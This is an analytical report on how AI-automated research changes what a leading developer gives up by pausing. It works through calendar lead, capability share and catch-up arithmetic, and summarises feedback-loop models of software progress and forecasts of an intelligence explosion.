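# How automated AI research changes the cost of a pause for a leading developer

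## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt to some of the work of making models more capable, with a stated scope and duration. By the simplest measure, a company that pauses for three months ends up three months behind where it would have been. Some researchers and company leaders think this understates the loss once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, because each advance then speeds up the next, and a month's pause gives up more capability than it did before. The leading company has the most reason to care because it could lose its lead.

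### How a frontier developer builds a model

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its researchers try out ideas in small experiments, while engineers collect data and write the training code. The next stage, pretraining, is a long and expensive run on thousands of specialised chips, in which a large model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. A shorter stage, post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions, write code or carry out long tasks. The company tests how capable and how dangerous the model is, and eventually sells access to it.

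In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that improvements made after the main training run take much less time. Training time limits how quickly one generation of models can help build the next, though AI may also shorten it.

Companies use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported this based on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Much of the argument about pausing depends on this practice, because it gives the developer of the best model a research tool that nobody else has yet.

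### Partial and full research automation

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research work that people used to do. It is partial if people still choose the directions and judge the results, and full if they do not. Toner and colleagues divide the work by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and assemble datasets. So far AI has helped most with the engineering.

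GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI systems did 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That is still partial automation, and the work that isn't automated limits how much faster research can go. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI reduces the coding time to nothing, the project runs only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company's in-house institute published in June 2026, reports that human code review became the new bottleneck once Claude, the company's model, was producing most of the code.

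Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case of automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. When the process is fully autonomous, its pace depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods, rather than on human working hours. The term is used inconsistently, which causes confusion. Anthropic reserves it for systems that can do the whole job autonomously, and wrote in June that this had not happened and was not inevitable. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, applies it to the partial loop already running. Anthropic's narrower sense is more useful here because a loop that includes people can stall in ways that a fully autonomous one cannot.

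Nobody knows when, or whether, an AI model will fully train its successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. At the 2025 workshop, most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very high automation or an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle this disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

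### What a company can pause

A "pause" could mean several different things. A company might stop pretraining larger models but continue its other work. It might stop all research meant to raise capability but keep selling its existing models. Or it might withhold a finished model from customers while its own researchers use it daily, which would do little to slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

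Two steps that Anthropic announced in November 2026 show how much the cost of a pause depends on its scope. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment not to use each new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training it. Other work continues, including capability research with older models. Häggström, who wants a full stop, thinks the 14 days absurdly short. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports the second step, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. Because the first step restricts a research tool while the second delays the product of the research, their costs need separate estimates.

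Pauses also differ in who takes part. A unilateral pause binds one company, while in a joint pause several companies stop under the same conditions, ideally with some way to check on each other. A company can also make a pause commitment, which is a public promise to pause if a stated condition is met. The company gives up little when it makes the promise, but possibly a great deal later.

### The premises

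The argument runs in five steps, the last of which is the conclusion.

1. *AI speeds up AI research.* The relevant quantity is the research speed multiplier: how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than it would without, other inputs being equal. Heavy use of AI tools does not establish it, nor does a rise in the amount of code, which can pile up in front of a bottleneck. Measurements of research speed inside the companies test this premise.

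2. *Better AI speeds it up further.* If every new model helped exactly as much as the last, research would run at a higher but constant speed, and a month of pausing would cost more than it did before automation without growing dearer after that. For the cost to keep climbing, the extra help from better models has to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Models of the feedback loop show what this requires, and estimates of the returns to software research show whether it is likely.

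3. *The developer with the best AI gains most.* It can use its best model before others can, and run many copies in parallel. But a rival with a slightly weaker model and far more chips might get more research done. The test is to compare developers' models, computing power and degree of automation, which is part of estimating how fast rivals catch up.

4. *Rivals do not get the gain at once.* Ideas leak through publications, departing staff and the products themselves. The slower the leak, the longer a leader keeps what it has gained. Evidence on how long followers have taken to match leaders bears directly on this.

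5. *So each month of pausing costs the leader more than it did before.* Even with the other four granted, the size of the cost depends on the arithmetic of leads and on how much of the loop the pause interrupts. A calculation of what one month gives up, and an account of the work that continues during a pause, put a figure on it for a given developer.

Of these premises, the one about rivals has drawn the most varied opinions. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator can have an effective monopoly for a while even when the idea is public. But in January 2025, a Chinese laboratory working under American export controls released DeepSeek-R1, which appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on whether early AI leads compound or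 erode, discusses this case and cautions that catching up in capability need not mean catching up economically. The episode does show that a lead in computing power doesn't guarantee that rivals will be slow to catch up, though it predates most of the automation at issue.

### From Good to the AI companies

The mathematician I. J. Good published the classic statement of the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument uses only the first two premises and does not consider competitors. He also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early.

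The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought in the competitors with the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but it slows if recalcitrance rises fast enough.

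Bostrom then asked how this would affect a race. In one example from the book, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival follows six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The lead stays at six months throughout, but the difference in ability becomes vast. Halting for six months at any point in that year would have brought the leader level with its rival. Bostrom called the possible outcome a decisive strategic advantage, which *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an essay critical of racing, quotes as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom also looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and satellite launch, and found that the second country trailed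 the first by roughly one month to five years.

Some people doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. Brundage's review of *Superintelligence* recounts the economist Robin Hanson's objection that innovation is spread across many contributors. Commenting under her own reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that it is improving about as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the same comments that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In both comments, the leader's advantage depends on how far automation has gone, and in 2014 it had barely begun.

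Bostrom's 2017 paper gave a reason other than domination to value a lead. In a tight race, a developer may be unable to win if it uses any safety method that causes delay. With a comfortable lead, it can use such methods and still win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to countries in the "The Free World Must Prevail" section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". On this view, a lead gives a developer time that it could use for a pause, among other things.

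By 2026 the companies themselves were reasoning this way in public. Anthropic wrote in June that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", and that one laboratory pausing alone would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive argued for slowing the growth of capabilities, partly because, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

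### Three claims that people run together

"Pausing now costs more" can mean that the developer gives up more progress by pausing, that it loses more of its lead over rivals, or that pausing is a mistake.

Forgone progress is the difference between the progress a developer makes with a pause and what it would have made without one. The argument that a pause causes this loss relies only on the premises about AI speeding up research, and it would apply even to a company with no competitors. If every developer paused together, each would forgo a great deal of progress, but their ranking might not change.

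Loss of position is measured against rivals, so any argument about it needs the premises about who gains and how slowly the gain spreads. A leader that pauses can also lose less position than its forgone progress would suggest. If followers make much of their progress by imitating the leader, they soon run out of things to imitate when it halts, and they slow down too. Even if AI gave no help with research, the leader would still lose position by pausing, at the old rate.

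The amount of progress or position a developer would lose by pausing cannot alone show that a pause is unwise. That is a value judgment, which depends on whether the benefits of a pause exceed its costs. The five steps above cover only the costs, and the acceleration that raises them may also raise the benefits. Toner and colleagues name two dangers of automated research: people understand and control less of the process, and they have less time to notice and respond to its results. Both dangers grow with the degree of automation. When research is moving faster, a month's pause therefore gives up more progress but also delays more change that nobody has had time to examine.

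This is why people who agree about the speed can disagree completely about pausing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and therefore wants a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and security are much better. Amodei also thinks progress is dangerously fast, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". It argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible.

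In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) responds that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland accepts that a lead is worth having. If negotiations failed and China raced on, Lifland thinks development should resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei appears to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

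## Calculating what a month of pausing costs

A leading developer that plans to use part of its lead for a pause needs to know how fast the pause will shrink that lead. In a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked how much capability or economic benefit a pause loses per unit of time, and had not seen a great analysis of the question. The loss of capability is fairly simple to calculate, but the answer depends heavily on the unit. With a one-month pause, a leader can lose twenty months of progress but only one month of its lead and almost none of its share of capability.

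### The units

Every version of the calculation needs a measure of capability. A common proxy is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. For example, a developer that doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs a third as much computation has six times as much effective compute.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year before AI began to help with research, it grew about 21% a month. At a research speed multiplier of 5, a developer makes five months' worth of progress at the old pace every calendar month, which multiplies its effective compute by about 2.6. At a multiplier of 20, its effective compute grows about 46-fold in a month. This calculation applies the multiplier to all of the growth, including the part that comes from buying chips, which AI researchers cannot speed up much, so it somewhat overstates growth at high multipliers.

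Old-pace months measure forgone progress, and three other units measure the leader's position relative to the follower. The *calendar lead* is the number of months the follower needs to reach where the leader is now. The *capability gap* is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's. The *capability share* is the leader's effective compute divided by the combined effective compute of both, so a leader with twice the follower's effective compute has a share of two thirds.

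### Two developers on the same path

Let F(t) be the leader's effective compute in month t. The follower follows the same path L months later, so it has F(t − L) in month t. The leader pauses in month s for D months, then resumes its path D months behind its original schedule.

When the leader stops, the follower is L months away from the leader's position. The leader stays there for D of those months while the follower keeps coming, which leaves

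calendar lead after the pause = L − D

A one-month pause shortens the leader's calendar lead by one month, whatever the growth rate, as long as the pause does not change the follower's progress.

The capability forgone does depend on growth. By the end of the pause the leader would have had F(s + D), but it still has F(s). If g is the average continuous growth rate over those months, then

F(s + D) ÷ F(s) = e^(g × D)

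When growth is slow, the fraction lost is roughly the growth rate g times the length of the pause D. At the old pace, g is 0.19 a month, so this approximation gives 19% for a one-month pause, close to the exact figure of 21%. At a multiplier of 5, g is 0.96, and the approximation gives 96%, far below the 161% the leader would have grown. Amodei attributes faster growth mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, but whatever the cause, a leader that pauses for a month then loses more progress but still only one month of calendar lead.

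Warnings about pausing often mix lost work with a lost lead. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, warns that a company pausing alone could "lose years of work and its place at the frontier". Even a short pause can lose years of work. At a multiplier of 20, a two-month pause forgoes 40 months of work at the old pace, which is more than three years. Whether the company loses its place depends on how the pause compares with its lead in calendar time, so a leader three months ahead that pauses for two months is still in front.

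The derivation assumes that the leader resumes exactly D months behind schedule, which may be too pessimistic if new chips keep arriving during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a pause in which they do. Its scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms the top human experts in virtually every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the speed of research.

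In this scenario, a developer that pauses has more chips when it resumes, so it does the remaining research faster than it otherwise would. Under Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final milestone by only about five months. If the same pause begins a year later, the delay is about nine months, because the developer forgoes twice as much research capacity. A pause of a given length therefore causes a longer delay the later it starts.

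Gan nevertheless counts both pauses as using 12 months of lead. The first capability level above the stopping point arrives 12 months late, and a rival could overtake the leader at that level even if the leader would have made up most of the delay by the end. A developer might also use its extra chips for something other than catching up. After a year's wait, it could follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of the half it needed before.

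### A three-month lead at three speeds

Now give the leader a calendar lead of three months, and let both developers run at the same constant multiplier throughout. The capability gap is

gap = 10^(multiplier × calendar lead ÷ 12)

If the follower is three months behind, the gap between the leader and the follower is a factor of about 1.8 at a multiplier of 1, about 18 at a multiplier of 5, and 100,000 at a multiplier of 20. A one-month pause reduces these gaps to about 1.5, 6.8 and 2,200.

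The leader's capability share after pauses of different lengths is as follows.

| Length of pause | Calendar lead left | Share at multiplier 1 | Share at multiplier 5 | Share at multiplier 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0.640 | 0.947 | 0.99999 |
| 1 month | 2 months | 0.595 | 0.872 | 0.9995 |
| 2 months | 1 month | 0.548 | 0.723 | 0.979 |
| 3 months | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 months | 1 month behind | 0.452 | 0.277 | 0.021 |

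In the first month of a pause, the leader loses 4.5 percentage points of share at the old pace, 7.5 points at a multiplier of 5, and 0.05 points at a multiplier of 20. The loss peaks at about nine points when the multiplier is a little above 3. Above that, faster research reduces the share the leader loses in the first month but increases the progress it forgoes.

The reason is that two things determine how quickly share drains away:

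share lost per month = g × share × (1 − share)

This gives the rate at any moment of the pause. Faster growth raises g, but it also widens the gap that a three-month lead represents, so the follower has very little effective compute compared with the leader. If a leader has 100,000 times its rival's effective compute and that advantage shrinks 46-fold, the leader still has about 2,200 times as much.

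The leader's heavy losses come later in the pause, when the follower catches up and overtakes it. At a multiplier of 20, the leader loses 48 points in the third month and another 48 in the fourth. At the old pace, it loses fewer than five points in any month. By this measure, acceleration makes a pause seem almost harmless early on but ruinous once it outlasts the lead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on the pause debate, describes the "surgical pause", in which a leader waits until it is about to build dangerous AI and then spends its lead on safety. If the rival is two years behind, the ideal pause lasts 1.9999 years. That is correct if the lead is measured in calendar time, since the leader still comes out ahead, though with a share barely above one half.

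The post acknowledges that nobody may know how long the lead is. Suppose a leader believes it is three months ahead and pauses for two, but its real lead was one month. At the old pace, it expected a share of 0.548 and ends up with 0.452. At a multiplier of 20, it expected 0.979 and ends up with 0.021. Supporters of the surgical pause recommend estimating the lead very conservatively, and the case for doing so is much stronger when research is fast.

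### When the leader has only just sped up

A constant multiplier leaves out the early period when the leader's research has sped up but the follower's has not. Suppose that a developer's research runs at the old pace until its AI reaches some level of ability, the automation threshold, and runs five times as fast after that. The leader crossed the threshold one month ago. The follower is on the same path, three months behind, so it will cross in two months.

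The leader is currently ahead by two months of progress at the old pace and one month at five times that pace, which equals seven months at the old pace, or a ratio of 3.8. If the leader pauses for a month, the follower advances by one old-pace month and the gap falls to six, whereas it would grow to eleven if the leader continued.

The leader's share drops from 0.79 to 0.76 during the pause, but without the pause it would have risen to 0.89. The pause therefore leaves the leader's share 13 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, though a before-and-after comparison shows a loss of only 3. A developer deciding whether to pause needs the 13-point figure, which is harder to obtain because it relies on a forecast of the leader's own progress.

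Because the lead shrinks slowly at first, a leader can also overestimate how long it can safely wait. Two months into the pause, it is still five months ahead at the old pace. Then the follower crosses the threshold and closes the entire remaining gap in the third month.

### Followers that learn from the leader

The derivation held the follower's path fixed, but a pause also slows a follower that imitates the leader, for example by training on the outputs of its models. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), separates two quantities that are equal on a shared path but differ in this case. The first is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The second, which is what calendar lead means here, is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead.

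In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and copying closes a fixed fraction δ of whatever gap G remains. A leader that halts stays ahead for

catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δ × G ÷ a)

In the old-pace example, the gap is three old-pace months and the follower was advancing by one a month before the halt. If all of that progress came from its own research, it catches up in three months, as before. If half came from copying, a is 0.5 and δ is one sixth, and catching up takes 4.2 months. A four-month pause then leaves the leader very slightly ahead, instead of a month behind as it would with no copying. If nine tenths came from copying, catching up takes about 7.7 months.

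The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan calculates that, for both estimates to hold, copying would have to supply between 58% and 94% of China's progress. That range depends on the group's judgments and the form of the model, so it is not a measurement of how much Chinese developers copy.

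A company that measures its lead by past release dates may underestimate how long it could pause. The one-for-one rule still holds for its forward-looking lead, so each month of pausing uses up one month of the time rivals would need to catch up.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that if speeds are constant, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In the example where half of the follower's progress comes from copying, if the leader slowed to three quarters of its old pace, its lead would shrink from three months towards one and a half, measured at the old pace, and level off there. At half the old pace, the lead would keep shrinking towards zero but never reach it. Even a slowdown that keeps the leader in front therefore leaves it less time for a full pause later.

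### When the calendar lead grows

Suppose now that nobody copies, but the two developers gain different amounts from automation. The leader has run at a multiplier of 5 for three months, so it is 15 old-pace months past the automation threshold. The follower is only now reaching that threshold. If it also runs at 5, it needs three months to get to where the leader is now, and the calendar lead is still three months. If it runs at only 2.5, it needs six months, so the calendar lead doubles.

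A widening capability gap is not evidence that this has happened. In the three-speed example the gap was ten times as large at a multiplier of 5 as at the old pace, with the follower three months behind in both cases. On an accelerating path the leader is always moving faster than the follower on any given date, simply because it is further along. The test is to compare the two at the same capability:

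calendar lead gained over a stretch = follower's time to cross it − leader's time to cross it

The calendar lead grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. The follower might be slower because it has fewer chips or gets less use from its AI, but whether followers are slower is an empirical question. A follower with a multiplier of 10 would match the leader's 15 months of progress at the old pace in a month and a half, halving the three-month lead.

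The lead keeps growing only if the follower remains slower at each new level of capability. A single setback, such as a failed training run, adds its delay only once. A lasting difference in speed makes the lead grow, but only at a steady rate. With the leader at 5 and the follower at 2.5, the calendar lead lengthens by one month every month. The lead compounds in the strict sense, growing faster as it gets larger, only if it also widens the difference in speed. That could happen if the leader's better products earned money for chips that the follower could not afford.

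This changes the cost of a pause. In the example with the slower follower, the leader is six months ahead. After a one-month pause it is five months ahead. Had it carried on, it would have been 20 old-pace months past the threshold with the follower at 2.5, and the remaining 17.5 would take the follower seven months. The pause has cost two months of calendar lead, one that the leader had and one that it would have gained. In general,

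calendar lead lost, compared with carrying on = D × leader's speed ÷ follower's speed

where the follower's speed is its speed over the ground the leader would have covered during the pause. With equal speeds over that ground the formula returns the earlier answer of D months. Only when the follower is slower there does a month's pause cost the leader more than a month of lead.

The same difference in speed, however, makes it easier to recover from a pause that lasts too long. In the calibrated example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader makes no progress for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. When the leader restarts, it passes the follower again and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The 13% comes from fitting the model to assumed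 lags and catch-up times, so the example shows that such a recovery is possible but is weak evidence about real companies.

### From effective compute to advantage

These ratios measure effective compute, which is only a proxy for capability, so equal ratios need not mean equal advantages. A developer with 100,000 times its rival's effective compute does not have products 100,000 times as useful. A doubling might let a model do a whole job unaided, which customers would notice at once, while a tenfold increase elsewhere on the scale might change little that they care about.

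Capability share also has this problem, and it assumes that two developers divide the advantage in proportion to their effective compute. With a third developer close behind, even the starting shares would be lower. Commercial advantage may also not be proportional to effective compute at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest in which the commercial prize depends on when companies reach a fixed level of capability. If this model is more accurate, a pause that delays a company's arrival by a month hurts its commercial prospects as much at a multiplier of 20 as at the old pace, provided that its rivals' dates stay the same.

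Strategic advantage is also hard to infer from a ratio. The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that an intelligence explosion could quickly open a large capability gap, but finds it unclear whether the leader could turn that gap into a decisive strategic advantage. The answer also affects how much it matters to be overtaken temporarily. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats being overtaken as the loss of a country's strategic position, but acknowledges that this is an assumption about the stakes. The assumption makes sense if a country can do something decisive with a temporary lead. If all that matters is who reaches the final milestone first, the leader that waited 36 months and was overtaken has lost nothing decisive.

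## Modelling the feedback loop

The cost of a month's pause depends on how fast research would have gone during that month. The examples so far used an assumed speed, but models of the feedback loop calculate it from the inputs to AI research. They also show whether the cost of pausing rises once, when AI takes over the research, or keeps rising afterwards.

### A law of motion for software

One of the simplest models of the feedback loop is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It covers the period after a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. The model holds the company's computing power constant from that day, so all further progress comes from better software, which includes training data, fine-tuning and the tools around an AI model as well as its algorithms.

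Three equations describe the loop:

change in S per unit of time = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1 − α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software. It doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. R is the research input, which combines cognitive labour L with C, the computing power available for experiments. The exponent α sets how much labour matters compared with experiments, and at its median value of 0.5 the two have equal weight. The exponent λ, 0.6 at the median, accounts for parallel researchers duplicating or waiting for each other's work. The exponent β, 0.25 at the median, makes improvements harder to find as software gets better. The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting speed.

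The third equation completes the feedback loop by relating research labour to the level of software. After full automation, the researchers are copies of the AI, so doubling the level of software doubles the labour. While people still do the research, better software does not create more researchers.

Together, the equations imply that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). At the median values, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 23% through the extra labour and lowers it by 16% because improvements become harder to find, for a net gain of about 3.5%.

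Forethought rewrites this with two quantities that are easier to estimate. The first, p, equals λα and measures how much the pace of progress responds to more parallel labour. The second is the returns to software research, r, which equals λα ÷ β. The rule for successive doublings is then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer.

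### Doublings by hand

Forethought puts the recent doubling time of software at three months. If full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. With p at 0.3, its median, and r held constant, the following doublings take these times:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| 2nd | 12.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
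| 3rd | 13.6 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 4th | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| 5th | 16.3 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| 10th | 25.5 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| 20th | 62.1 | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| Time for all 20 | 605 days | 228 days | 168 days |

The first five doublings take about two months in every column, so a company would struggle to tell from its own progress which value of r applied. But by the twentieth, software is doubling ten times as fast at r = 1.2 as at r = 0.7.

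The value of p affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last if p is 0.3, and 6.7% less if p is 0.6.

If every doubling took 3.4% less time than the one before, as in the last column, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 335 days. Software can't improve without limit, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like an expert.

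### The jump and the ceiling

Forethought therefore adds a limit to how far software can improve. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, and r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings before the limit, and progress slows from then on.

The full model has four uncertain inputs. The initial speed-up in software progress ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The starting value of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the next section covers the evidence for it. The distance to the ceiling ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which Forethought equates with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. The last input, p, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6.

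Forethought's median estimate is that full automation would speed up progress eightfold, far less than the increase in labour. Its definition of full automation is that each human researcher is replaced with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, so labour grows 900-fold. In the equations, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by only 2.8, because they work in parallel and share the same computing power. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. The product is about 15, and surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

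The simulation drew values from these ranges many times. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace fitted into one year, and in about 20% more than ten years did. For four months, the shares were about 40% and 10%. These figures refer to overall progress, which Forethought attributes half to software and half to computing power, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress.

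Under the rule with the median inputs, nearly all of the gain in the first year after automation comes from the initial jump to eight times the old speed of software progress. Software doubles about 35 times that year, which amounts to 4.4 years of overall progress. If the speed had stayed at eight times the old one, the total would have been 4.0 years. The speed peaks about five months in, at a third above its level just after the jump, and by the end of the year it is a third below that level.

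If r instead starts at 2.4, well inside Forethought's range, the pace climbs to nearly 60 times its initial level in less than four months. Software would then double about every five hours, much faster than anyone could train a new model. A variant of the simulation accounts for training time by using some of the software gains to shorten training runs, and its results barely differ from the main ones.

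Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises readers to trust at most one significant figure. It is least confident in its estimate of the distance to the ceiling. The model leaves out both breakthroughs that would open a new route to progress and the chance that current methods stop working soon after automation. In the scenario, the company never pauses for people to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk.

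### Coding first, then research taste

Forethought treats research as a single kind of labour. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment worth more:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

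The model has three stages. In the first, AI improves until it becomes an Automated Coder, which a company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The group calls the result a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. The third stage is the intelligence explosion.

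Once coding takes little time, computing power limits experiments, and further improvements in coding matter less and less. The feedback loop then depends on research taste, which is judgement about which experiments to run. If a doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than it raises the difficulty of research, progress accelerates through better taste alone. This is Forethought's condition with better taste in place of more labour. If taste improves too slowly, the acceleration ends and further progress has to wait for more chips.

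With Eli Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance that it would follow within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, considered it the best model of its kind but trusted its predictions of dates more than its predictions of how fast the intelligence explosion would be.

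The group had already published a much faster scenario, *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others wrote in April 2025. It depends on a research multiplier, meaning how many times faster research goes with AI than with people alone. According to Forethought, the analysis behind the scenario gives a multiplier of 5 for an AI that matches the best human programmers and 417 for one that matches the best researchers. One month at 417 would bring almost 35 years of software progress at the old pace, but even the most distant ceiling in Forethought's range is only 32 such years away, so the multiplier could not last that long. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median at roughly 20%.

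Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%.

The model also changed that month. It had predicted the date of an Automated Coder from the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

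*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also accounted for the time needed to train a model with each new set of software improvements. This made very fast explosions less likely, whereas a similar adjustment by Forethought had made little difference, so the two groups disagree about how much training time would slow the feedback loop.

Less than three months later, new data contradicted the model. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

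The group responded by keeping only the simulated paths that matched the new figure. Half of those paths reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. That halfway date moves later if the paths must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because many of the fastest ones are excluded. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Every forecaster in the group now expects the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

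The February date deserves less weight than the broader forecast. It comes from a small, unusual part of a model that had just failed a test, and the group had only tentative explanations for the failure. METR also would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 for Anthropic's total speed-up.

### Hardware and money

Both models assume that AI progress does not affect the supply of chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop this assumption. In their model, several sectors do research, and an advance in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also provides more money for research, which creates a second feedback loop.

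Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. Software research can therefore contribute to explosive growth even if its r is below 1.

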